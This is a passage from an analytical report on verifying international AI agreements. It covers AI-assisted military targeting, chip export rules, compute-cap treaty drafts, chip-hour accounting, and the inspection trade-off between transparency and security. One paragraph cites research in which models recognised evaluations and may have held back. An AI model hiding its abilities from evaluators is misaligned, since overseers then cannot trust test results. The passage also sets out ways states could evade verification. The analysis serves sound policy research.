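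The work would have looked just as ordinary at the data centre that served the model. To pick out a target from reports, a model reads a lot of text and images and writes a short answer, as it does when processing insurance claims. The methods for recognising training would correctly label both tasks as inference.

Measuring the amount of computing would not have helped to identify the military use either. Suppose that a model with 100 billion parameters processed a million tokens of intelligence for each of 13,000 targets. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, this would take 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 1,400 chip-hours if each chip sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. A data centre with 10,000 chips could do it in under nine minutes. The real figure could easily be 100 times higher, but the same data centre would still need only about 14 hours. Nuclear material accounting can work only because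 a bomb requires kilograms of fissile material. Nothing suggests that AI-assisted targeting requires a comparable minimum amount of computing.

The building might have been more revealing. A data centre cleared for secret material is cut off from the public internet and employs people with security clearances, and an inspector would notice both. These are decent evidence of a military or intelligence customer, but they don't show what the customer is doing, because armed forces also use computers for payroll, translation and medical records. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* lists a civilian rescue operation in Afghanistan in 2021 among Maven's uses, alongside strikes in Somalia, Iraq and Syria.

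### Nuclear-weapons simulation on commercial-type chips

Scientific computing has the same problem, even when no language model is involved. Since the United States halted nuclear test explosions in 1992, its weapons laboratories have relied heavily on computer simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California runs much of this simulation on El Capitan, which led the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in November 2025. The machine has more than 44,000 MI300A chips from the American company AMD.

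The MI300A is closely related to the MI300X, which AMD sells to cloud companies for running AI models. Both use the same graphics-processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do most of the arithmetic). The MI300X has eight of them, while the MI300A has six, plus three dies of general-purpose processors. The MI300A is also used outside weapons work, for example in the University of Stuttgart's Hunter supercomputer, which runs engineering and climate research.

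A single supercomputer can switch between civilian and weapons work. In 2025, before Livermore moved El Capitan to classified work, researchers used more than 43,000 of its chips to prepare a system for forecasting tsunamis off the Pacific Northwest. An inspector would have found the same chips in the same racks before and after the switch.

An inspector could probably tell weapons simulations from AI training by their numerical precision. Weapons codes usually store each number in 64 bits to keep small rounding errors from building up over many steps, whereas AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. Chip designs have begun to reflect this difference. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra AI chip performs 64-bit arithmetic at less than a twentieth of the speed of the company's older H100. But climate and tsunami models also use 64-bit numbers, so precision would not distinguish them from weapons simulations.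 Programmers can also imitate 64-bit arithmetic on AI chips by combining many low-precision operations.

A weapons simulation differs from a civilian one in its program and data, such as data on how plutonium behaves under extreme pressure. These are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets. When the IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a bomb, it relied on intelligence and published papers, not on an examination of chips.

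Nuclear weapons research and commercial AI already overlap at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer for researchers from all three US nuclear-weapons laboratories. Venado is built with NVIDIA chips that are also sold commercially. For its next classified machine, Mission, Los Alamos has chosen NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, which the company designed mainly for AI data centres.

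### Where the two uses might separate

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, takes Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability and applies it to the stages through which an AI model passes. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, reasons that a technology can be hard to identify at one stage and easier at another, so a single score for AI hides where a verifier should look. The expectations for the four stages are:

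| Stage | How easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Data: low. Algorithms: very low. Computing power: low to medium |
| Capabilities | Harder as models become more general, learn more about sensitive subjects, or become more difficult to assess |
| Use cases | Hardware: high. Software: medium. Information environment: medium |
| Deployment | Easier if civilian and military versions specialise, harder if civilian advances carry over to the military |

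Hickey rates computing power above the other inputs because governments can trace the machines that make advanced chips, and because a large training run needs conspicuous amounts of electricity and cooling. Both facts help in finding a training run, but neither indicates who will use the model. Fine-tuning data is a little more informative, since satellite images of missile launchers suggest a military purpose in a way that general internet data doesn't.

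Hardware gets the highest rating because weapons are specialised. The Aegis missile-defence system can stop short- and medium-range missiles but performs poorly against longer-range ones. According to Hickey, Vladimir Putin accepted its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009 because it posed little threat to Russia's missiles. A general model has no such limits on the tasks it can do, so deploying one reveals less about its owner's intentions.

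The high rating for hardware is of limited use, because an inspector can recognise a missile but can't tell by looking at it whether officers chose its target with Maven, older software or a paper map. Hickey accepts that it would be difficult to confirm which model a weapon uses, partly because its owner can easily change the software. The resulting advice is to limit weapons platforms instead of models. That is sensible, but it amounts to ordinary arms control and would not restrict systems like Maven.

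Hickey imagines a conversion rate for deployment, y/x, where x is the percentage improvement in civilian capability and y is the resulting percentage improvement in military capability. If the ratio is close to 1, the two are hard to tell apart. In July 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low and the military's use of general models "very limited". The Iran war has made that judgement out of date. Hickey also expected most military AI to run on older, tougher chips, except for AI that processes intelligence, as Maven does.

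### Measuring isotopes and testing models

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that inspectors who can't observe what a model is used for could get evidence comparable to a nuclear inspector's by measuring what it can do. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopic ratios, but AI capabilities "have no equivalent". Evaluators can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform a task, but a failure doesn't show that the ability is absent. They may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have recognised the test and held back, which uranium can't do. Rost cites research in which models detected with up to 80% accuracy that they were being evaluated.

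Rost is right about individual samples, because a laboratory can measure enrichment within a known margin of error, while no evaluator can certify that a model is unable to identify targets. The contrast is weaker for whole countries, since the IAEA cannot prove that a state has no hidden enrichment plant, just as an evaluator cannot prove that a model has no hidden ability.

Even a perfect test of what an AI model can do would not show what its owner wants it for. Claude can presumably analyse a satellite photograph for a farmer, an insurer or a general. Uranium enriched to 90% has few uses, so measuring its enrichment narrows down what its owner might want it for, whereas a more accurate test of a general-purpose model would only reveal more possible uses.

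### Checking the customer

Hickey writes that whether a system is civilian or military "depends on who the user is". If so, a verifier could check the user instead of the chips. Companies that rent out computing power already check their users to some extent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving these companies legal duties like those of banks, which must verify their customers' identities and keep records to prevent money laundering.

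A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and has basic technical readings from the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a large job is training or inference and how much computing it took. Finding out what kind of data a customer trained on would require access to their code and data. The researchers hope "confidential computing", in which the hardware keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner, will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing the rest.

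These checks are good at catching a known buyer. A provider could refuse a sanctioned arms company, or report that an unfamiliar customer had suddenly rented 20,000 chips. The checks work less well when several companies separate the chip provider from the user. Under the 2024 arrangement for Claude, Amazon supplied the computing, Anthropic the model and Palantir the system in which government analysts worked. Amazon could have known that it was hosting a classified service, but it could not have told from its bills whether someone was planning an air strike or summarising a budget.

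Some customers also do both military and civilian work. An aerospace company may design airliners and bombers, and a university may have a few defence contracts among thousands of civilian projects. A provider that approves or refuses such a customer as a whole will either allow its military work or block its civilian work. When an AI company owns its data centres, the provider and the customer are the same company, so an outside regulator has to make the check. Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to these companies. They stress that the scheme needs wide international adoption, because customers could otherwise move to countries with looser rules.

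### The US rule on remote access

The United States has gone furthest in using the customer's identity, in place of a physical marker, to tell weapons use from civilian use. Its export controls had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to 2009, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power remotely was not an export.

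The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The bureau decides on licences case by case. It gives military reasons for the rule, including weapons development and cyber-espionage, but an exporter has to establish the customer's nationality and ownership, not its military ties.

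Law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains to clients how to count computing power towards the threshold of 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. NVIDIA's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives nearly 16,000 units, so about 760 of these chips reach the threshold. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among data centres that function as one. If a data centre starts serving such a customer after the chips have arrived, it needs a licence at that point.

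Using nationality as a test for military use restricts some civilian users and misses some military ones. A Chinese company that wants 5,000 chips to train a medical model needs a licence, just as a missile designer does. A Chinese military contractor renting 700 H200s would fall below the threshold. With those chips it could complete the targeting work in the earlier example in about two hours, or train a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in a little over six months. Other export restrictions might still apply if the United States had already identified the company as a military contractor. The rule also depends on companies knowing who their customers are, which can be difficult when a customer uses a front company in a third country.

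These errors are less serious if the real aim is to limit how much computing power Chinese companies have for any purpose. The bureau says it wants to undermine their ability to train advanced models, and ownership is a reasonable test for that. But ownership would be a poor basis for a treaty, because two rivals could hardly agree to a rule that treated only one side's companies as suspect.

The rule depends mostly on who the customer is, but it has one exemption based on activity. The rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos that people see online, because the bureau considers them less of a threat. A data centre that relies on the exemption therefore has to know what its customer is using the chips for. Recommender systems are neural networks too, and companies train and run them on the same kinds of chips as language models.

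### Declarations, contracts and visible effects

A government can also ask companies what they intend to do. Under a rule from January 2026, the United States may license sales of H200 chips to China on several conditions. An independent laboratory must check the chips' technical capabilities before they leave the country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The exporter must confirm that the chips won't have a military use, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The exporter must also describe how the buyer will screen out unauthorised remote users, and list any intended remote users from China and several other countries.

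A laboratory can measure what a chip can do, but its intended use is covered by the exporter's signed statement. That statement is useful because a false one exposes the exporter to prosecution and gives investigators a claim to check against later evidence. But an honest exporter may be wrong about what a buyer will do in three years. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* argues that effective control would require verifying each chip's location, user and use throughout its life, and that existing chips lack the mechanisms for this.

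Contracts between AI companies and their customers have a similar weakness. Anthropic could set conditions on how the military used Claude, and Amodei judged that targeting met them if a human made the final decision, but he made that judgement without knowing what Claude had contributed at Minab. A contract can prohibit a category of use and give the company grounds to withdraw. But unless the company can also see the records, it has to take the customer's word for how the model is otherwise used. Trump's order to stop using Claude shows the risk of relying on such declarations, because a verifier who had accepted it as evidence that use had ended would have been wrong within hours.

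When inspectors can't examine capabilities, Vaynman and Volpe recommend watching the effects of use instead. The effects of the Iran campaign were visible to everyone. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the campaign's scale and pace as new, though AI already helps with targeting in several other armed forces. But an outside observer could not have inferred Claude's involvement from the number of strikes, because a large staff with months to prepare could also have drawn up a list of 1,000 targets.

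It is no easier to tell from a single strike whether AI played a part. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, who says that such deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up the same mistake. The ruins of the Minab school could help investigators establish which weapon hit it, but they would need the military's own records to learn whether software proposed the target and whether anyone checked it.

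## A draft agreement to limit large training runs: counting declared chip use

When inspectors cannot tell what a computation is for, states could still agree on a rule that does not depend on its purpose. They would declare all large-scale computing, limit the size of training runs, and treat unexplained chip-hours as a violation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of this kind of agreement, with principles borrowed from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out a far more detailed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

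Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that many experts put the risk of extinction nearer 10%. The draft agreement is useful even to people who reject its premise, because it shows what any limit on training would require of inspectors.

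### What the draft permits, restricts and monitors

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. A technical body would run the inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. The rules for a training run depend on its size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run in advance and gives access to code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
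| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. People could keep running existing models, so chatbots would stay available but would hardly improve. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and more efficient ways of training general-purpose models.

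The main limit is low, at 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose that figure because they don't expect models trained below it with 2025 methods to be dangerous, so a modest violation would not immediately be a disaster. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

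The draft agreement would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, if they use 8-bit numbers and run at half their peak speed.

Two provisions put the burden of proof on the operator. Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Article VII requires the operator to switch off chips if inspectors cannot get enough assurance about what those chips are doing. Both go further than the "purposes unknown" rule in nuclear safeguards, which Carlson reads as requiring evidence that diversion is more likely than not.

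### How many chip-hours inspectors must explain

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a training run achieves 40% of that peak. The site then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, which is about 29 days, or 7.9% of a year. To rule out one such run, inspectors must therefore verify more than about 92% of the site's chip-hours for the year.

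In general, the share of chip-hours that can safely go unexplained is

C / (N × s × u × T),

where C is the forbidden amount of computing, N the number of chips, s their peak speed, u the fraction of that speed a hidden run would achieve and T the length of the period. At the same site, lower limits leave much less room:

| Forbidden run | Chip-hours it needs | Share of the year's chip-hours that inspectors must verify |
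|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 92.1% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 99.2% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | 99.92% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | 99.992% |

The bottom two rows show the draft's own limits. No method of measuring what chips do has come close to that accuracy at a large data centre, so the draft would have to rely there on making large training runs physically difficult or on people reporting them.

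Even the 92% figure is optimistic. An operator whose hidden run achieved 60% of peak speed would need only 5.3% of the year. An operator who saved a half-trained model and finished it the following year would need about 4% of each year, much like someone taking 160 grams of plutonium a week. A hidden run spread across ten sites of this size could take 0.8% of the year at each site.

### Registers of chips and their work

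The count starts with a register of chips. Under the draft, each state would have 120 days to gather its larger clusters into declared facilities and list the type, number and location of their chips, with serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that states could set up such a register in under a year. Inspectors can check the register by counting chips and reading serial numbers. These checks depend on inspectors knowing about every building that contains a large number of chips.

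Operators would also keep a register of what the chips did. For a training run, the entry would include the code, data, settings and regular snapshots of the parameters, so that someone else could repeat any part of the run. This is also technically easy, but the register would contain nearly everything a competitor might want to steal.

Inspectors could check entries without reading them all by matching them to known signatures. They would see the code briefly while the operator ran a common permitted job, such as serving a particular model, and would record the job's power draw and network traffic. After that, they would check only that later measurements matched the recording. The operator could use harmless text for the recording, because power draw and network traffic should be much the same whether the model is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity.

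Scher and Thiergart expected this method to take less than two years to develop, though they did not know how much a job's signature would vary. Kimpson's later experiment suggests that this variation is a problem, because recordings from a single day worked poorly for recognizing text generation on other days.

An operator could also imitate the signature of a permitted use. If inference uses 20% of a chip's capacity and training normally uses 40%, training slowed to 20% would look more like inference but take twice as long. A government determined to cheat might accept that delay.

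### Re-running a sample

Inspectors can test whether declared work happened by repeating some of it. For training, they would pick two consecutive snapshots of the model at random, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the earlier one, and check whether the result matched the later one. For inference, they would run a random sample of prompts through the declared model and compare the answers with the original ones.

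This needs a data centre that both sides trust. In the arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier supplies and guards the chips so that the operator cannot rig the test, while the operator controls what leaves the building to stop the verifier from taking the model. The result might be just "pass" or "fail".

Inspectors can catch widespread false declarations by re-running a small random sample of the declared segments. If a share f of the segments is false and inspectors re-run n of them, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 8% of segments false, 50 re-runs would find one about 98% of the time. If only 0.08% are false, the chance falls to 4%, and inspectors would need about 3,700 re-runs to raise it to 95%.

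These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a false segment, which is far from certain. A dishonest operator could submit training code that overwrites the parameters with values prepared in advance. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring a random order for the training data and checking that each snapshot has memorised the data used just before it was saved. Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments. Random ordering also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training.

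A re-run can fail to match even when the declaration was honest. Computers round their results, and chips that perform many additions at once may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the last digits. Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles to reproducing inference and a fairly simple remedy for each, such as using whole numbers. Training is harder to reproduce exactly, so inspectors would need to know how much difference to tolerate.

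Scher and Thiergart rated re-running moderately feasible and estimated it would take one to five years to develop. Much of the work is in the trusted data centre, because each side would have to believe that nobody in the supply chain had put a hidden weakness into the centre's chips.

### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could avoid classifying some of the work by preventing large groups of chips from training together. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into "pods" of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and a bandwidth limit of 1 megabit a second in and out.

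They derive the limit from Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters:

- In ordinary training, each pod would send and receive about 810 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction.
- A pod that read prompts as fast as it could would need about 85 kilobytes of text a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.
- A cheater might compress the gradients 100-fold and exchange them 100 times less often, which would reduce the flow to about 13 megabytes a second.
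- A limit of 1 megabit, or 125 kilobytes, a second would still slow this training about 100-fold, while leaving enough room for the text.

The allowance for cheating is rough because it multiplies results from separate experiments. In one, a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than with normal training when updates were exchanged only once every 125 steps.

Under the limit, loading the Llama model into a pod would take about 75 days, so the operator would need a fast connection periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to supervise these connections, since gradients could also pass through them. They might also have to enclose each pod in metal, because a hidden radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for the pod to join a training run. Models that produce images or video might not work under the limit.

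In return, inspectors would not need to see any code. They would check cables and network equipment and watch them with cameras. Scher and Thiergart considered this one of the most promising methods and gave two estimates of how long it would take to develop, under one year and under two years.

The method works better when only very large runs are forbidden. If each chip ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, one pod working alone would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors who trusted that the pod was working alone could therefore count all of its chip-hours as explained. But the same pod could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months and 10²³ in 23 days. To enforce the 2025 draft, inspectors would need much smaller pods, which could not serve large models efficiently, or another way to monitor what each pod was doing.

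### How long declared work should have taken

Re-running declared work can show that the operator did it, but not that it took as long as the operator says. The operator could finish a job early and use the remaining hours for something else.

Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the number of chip-hours that a declared job should need and comparing it with the number the chips were active, which electricity meters can show. The estimate is

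chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful work. Depending on the job, hardware and software, it can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%.

Small errors in the utilisation estimate matter. Suppose inspectors assume that the 100,000-chip site achieved 40% utilisation, but the operator actually achieved 45%. The declared work would then take only 89% of the time allowed. The remaining 11% of the year is 97 million chip-hours, more than a hidden 10²⁶ FLOP run would need. If inspectors instead assume 45% and an honest operator achieves 40%, 11% of the year is unexplained and the operator faces a false accusation.

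Baker and colleagues would set the assumed utilisation high, to leave no room for cheating, and offer technical help to operators who fell short of it. They would also check physical signatures, since a new technique that sped up the work might change its pattern of power use. The approach is sensible, but nobody has shown that it can keep the error within a few per cent across the full range of jobs in a commercial data centre.

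### Six layers of verification

No single tool covers everything, so Baker and colleagues combine them. A complete system has to establish that operators did the work they declared, that this work complied with the rules, that known data centres did nothing else on a large scale, and that there are no large hidden ones. A cheat will look for the weakest of these checks. The six proposed "layers" are meant to cover all four, each in a largely independent way:

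| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip signs a record of each job | Current chips are probably too easy to hack |
| Network taps | Devices copy random samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power and other signals, and trusted chips re-run declared work | Several technical problems are unsolved |
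| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations to inspectors in private | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees about the declarations | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use their own spies and surveillance | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people are the closest to being ready. Large AI projects have involved many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper listed 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini paper listed 1,254. An agreement could require companies to send relevant employees to the inspectors' office regularly, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. These layers also support the technical ones, because tampering with thousands of sensors takes accomplices, who could report it. The three layers will weaken if AI agents allow a much smaller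 team to run a secret project.

The six layers are more a research plan than a system states could install now, because the technical ones need much more work. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding external sensors would be cheaper, but a precise system might need one for every chip. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they considered, but they say engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

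### Where the comparison with plutonium breaks down

Counting chip-hours resembles calculating the material balance at a reprocessing plant, with unexplained chip-hours in place of "material unaccounted for". The total available is easier to calculate for chips, because it is the number of chips at the declared site multiplied by the number of hours. Most of the error comes from estimating how many chip-hours the declared work used.

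The main difference is that weighing the remaining plutonium can reveal a theft, but chip use leaves nothing to measure afterwards. If the sensors at the 100,000-chip site failed for a month, counting the chips would not show what they had been used for during that time, which is long enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Inspectors would have to rely on the operator's records and whatever employees told them. This is a good reason for the draft's rule that operators must switch off chips that inspectors cannot monitor.

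A hidden training run leaves behind a model, which is only a file. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Neutron detectors at a doorway can pick up plutonium being carried out of a plant, but no comparable instrument can identify a stolen or secret model on a drive.

### Hidden chips, scattered chips and better methods

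This accounting applies only to chips that inspectors know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to find the others, including satellite images, electricity data, customs records and bank reports, along with ways to evade each one. A state could put a data centre underground and release its heat into a lake, build it inside a power station, or buy chips through shell companies.

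Scher and colleagues reply that large sites are still hard to hide. They think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For smaller sites, they would rely on sales records, police powers, informants and surprise inspections. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

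That reply works much better for a high limit than for the one in the draft. At the speeds assumed above, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in a year takes about 7,900 chips, close to the number that agencies can probably find, while reaching 10²⁴ takes only about 80. Lowering the limit keeps models further from dangerous abilities but makes cheating much easier to hide. Scher and colleagues accept that secret state projects could defeat the agreement and that its success is hard to predict.

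Eighty chips could also be split into five groups of 16, each small enough to stay outside a declared facility. The draft forbids owners from linking such groups to do one job, and restricts research into training methods that would let scattered chips work together. Inspectors could hardly detect a violation from outside, since the groups might look like any small business's computers. Baker and colleagues note that tracking chips from the factory and encouraging informants would still help when a project is spread over many sites. Both methods are more likely to expose a project with thousands of chips than one with 80.

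Better training methods pose a more lasting problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP by using about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which three chips could perform in a year. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider certainly wrong and perhaps impossible.

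This is why they also want to restrict research. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and propose interviews, checks on where these people work, and auditors inside some organisations. But the draft permits research on specific applications and forbids research that advances general abilities, so inspectors would have to judge what a project was for. Counting chip-hours was meant to avoid that judgement.

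Baker and colleagues have a more modest aim. They think verification could delay the spread of a given AI ability while governments prepare defences, but probably cannot hold it back indefinitely. This aim is easier to justify because it doesn't require a worldwide ban on ideas to last for decades.

AI agents make the problem more urgent. The draft could concentrate on training because, Scher and colleagues write, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much as of August 2025. They warn that an agreement reached after models gain that ability would need more intrusive controls on inference. OpenAI's October 2026 figures for its research agents suggest that models may be close to that point or already past it. Controls on inference would have to separate harmful from harmless uses of the same model. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*,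 Scher (2025) acknowledges that telling benign from dangerous AI is a challenge for verification.

### Proposals from AI companies in 2026

In November 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI made proposals that don't start from a fixed number of FLOP. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

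A national regulator could enforce most of this without trusted data centres or slow links, because evaluators could read the company's job logs and the law could punish companies for falsifying them. The waiting period would be harder to enforce, because evaluators would need to know what employees were using the new model for, which they cannot learn from a count of chip-hours.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. An evaluator would test the finished model without needing to know how much computing went into it, so better training methods would not make the limit outdated.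 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in December that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

Both proposals would still need some accounting if the parties did not trust each other. Baker and colleagues distinguish between showing that a company did something, such as testing a declared model, and showing that it did nothing forbidden. Evaluators can establish the first by examining that model. To establish the second, they must also rule out that the company secretly trained a stronger model, and they would need to know how its other chips had been used.

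## A US-China monitoring agreement: what inspection would reveal besides compliance

To rule out secret training, inspectors have to account for everything else a data centre does. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone leave too much room for hidden work. Inspectors would therefore ask for more access to buildings where a company's customers, an intelligence agency and an army may all use the same chips.

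Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China to explore the consequences. Each state would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and could carry out such a run only with monitoring. National laws would oblige AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare narrow reports from these records with lists of chips, and could ask to visit a site if something looked wrong.

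The agreement would not limit the size of declared runs. Its benefit would be to warn each state of what the other was building. Daley assumes that both states want this warning but accepts that they may not. A government that expected a short lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to sign.

### What the secretariat would ask for

Daley lists the information a monitor might seek and the secrets it could expose. Matching the two gives roughly this:

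| Request | Use in checking compliance | What else it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and locations of chips | Calculating the computing power available | How much computing the state could mobilise in a crisis |
| Connections between chips | Finding groups that could train one model together | Bottlenecks, and how a company organises its largest runs |
| Use of the chips over time | Finding unexplained chip-hours | The pace of experiments, and how often equipment fails |
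| Network traffic | Telling training from other work | Which sites support military or intelligence work |
| Details of the training job | Checking the size of the run | Methods that competitors would like to copy |

Even honest records of permitted work can reveal commercial and military information. Suppose a Chinese company declares a 60-day training run. After three weeks its chips stand idle for nine days and then repeat a week of earlier work. The company has broken no rule, but American analysts now know that the training went wrong and that the new model will be about 16 days late. Or suppose that during a military crisis 30,000 chips at three commercial sites stop their usual work within six hours. The secretariat needs that record to account for the chip-hours, but the record also shows which sites the armed forces rely on and how quickly the forces can take over those sites.

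Daley points out that a rival could learn more by combining the reports with satellite images, scientific publications, and data on electricity use and hiring. Removing company names from the reports would therefore offer limited protection.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models this problem as a bargain between a state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. For a deal to work, the chance of catching cheating must be high enough to deter the first state from trying it. But monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and use what it has learnt to attack or to build up its own forces.

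The first requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded, G the gain from success, k the cost of trying and S what the state would lose if the deal collapsed. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

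The left side includes λ because the deal also collapses when an attempt succeeds and the new weapons become known. Suppose λ is 10%, k is negligible and success is worth five times as much as the deal. Monitors then need at least a 44% chance of catching an attempt, or 78% if success is worth eight times as much as the deal. A monitor therefore has to demand more access when a secret lead in AI seems to be worth more.

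The second requirement sets a maximum level of inspection, which depends on how much damage the disclosed information could do. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of inspection works, even though both states would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman also show that if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, some level of it would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. The main obstacle in their model is therefore the information that honest states would have to reveal.

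Coe and Vaynman optimistically assume in their model that monitors never accuse an honest state of cheating. They accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, and the tests for recognising AI training do produce them.

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what other secrets the inspected site holds. Enrichment plants are few, large and mostly separate from the rest of a country's armed forces. The trade-off is much worse for data centres because AI is used widely across the armed forces and the economy.

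Iraq shows how much harm the trade-off can do. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

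In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether inspectors' requests endanger the regime, which supports this account. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war. That claim is harder to establish because it depends on how the American government would have responded if inspectors had found no violations.

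### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

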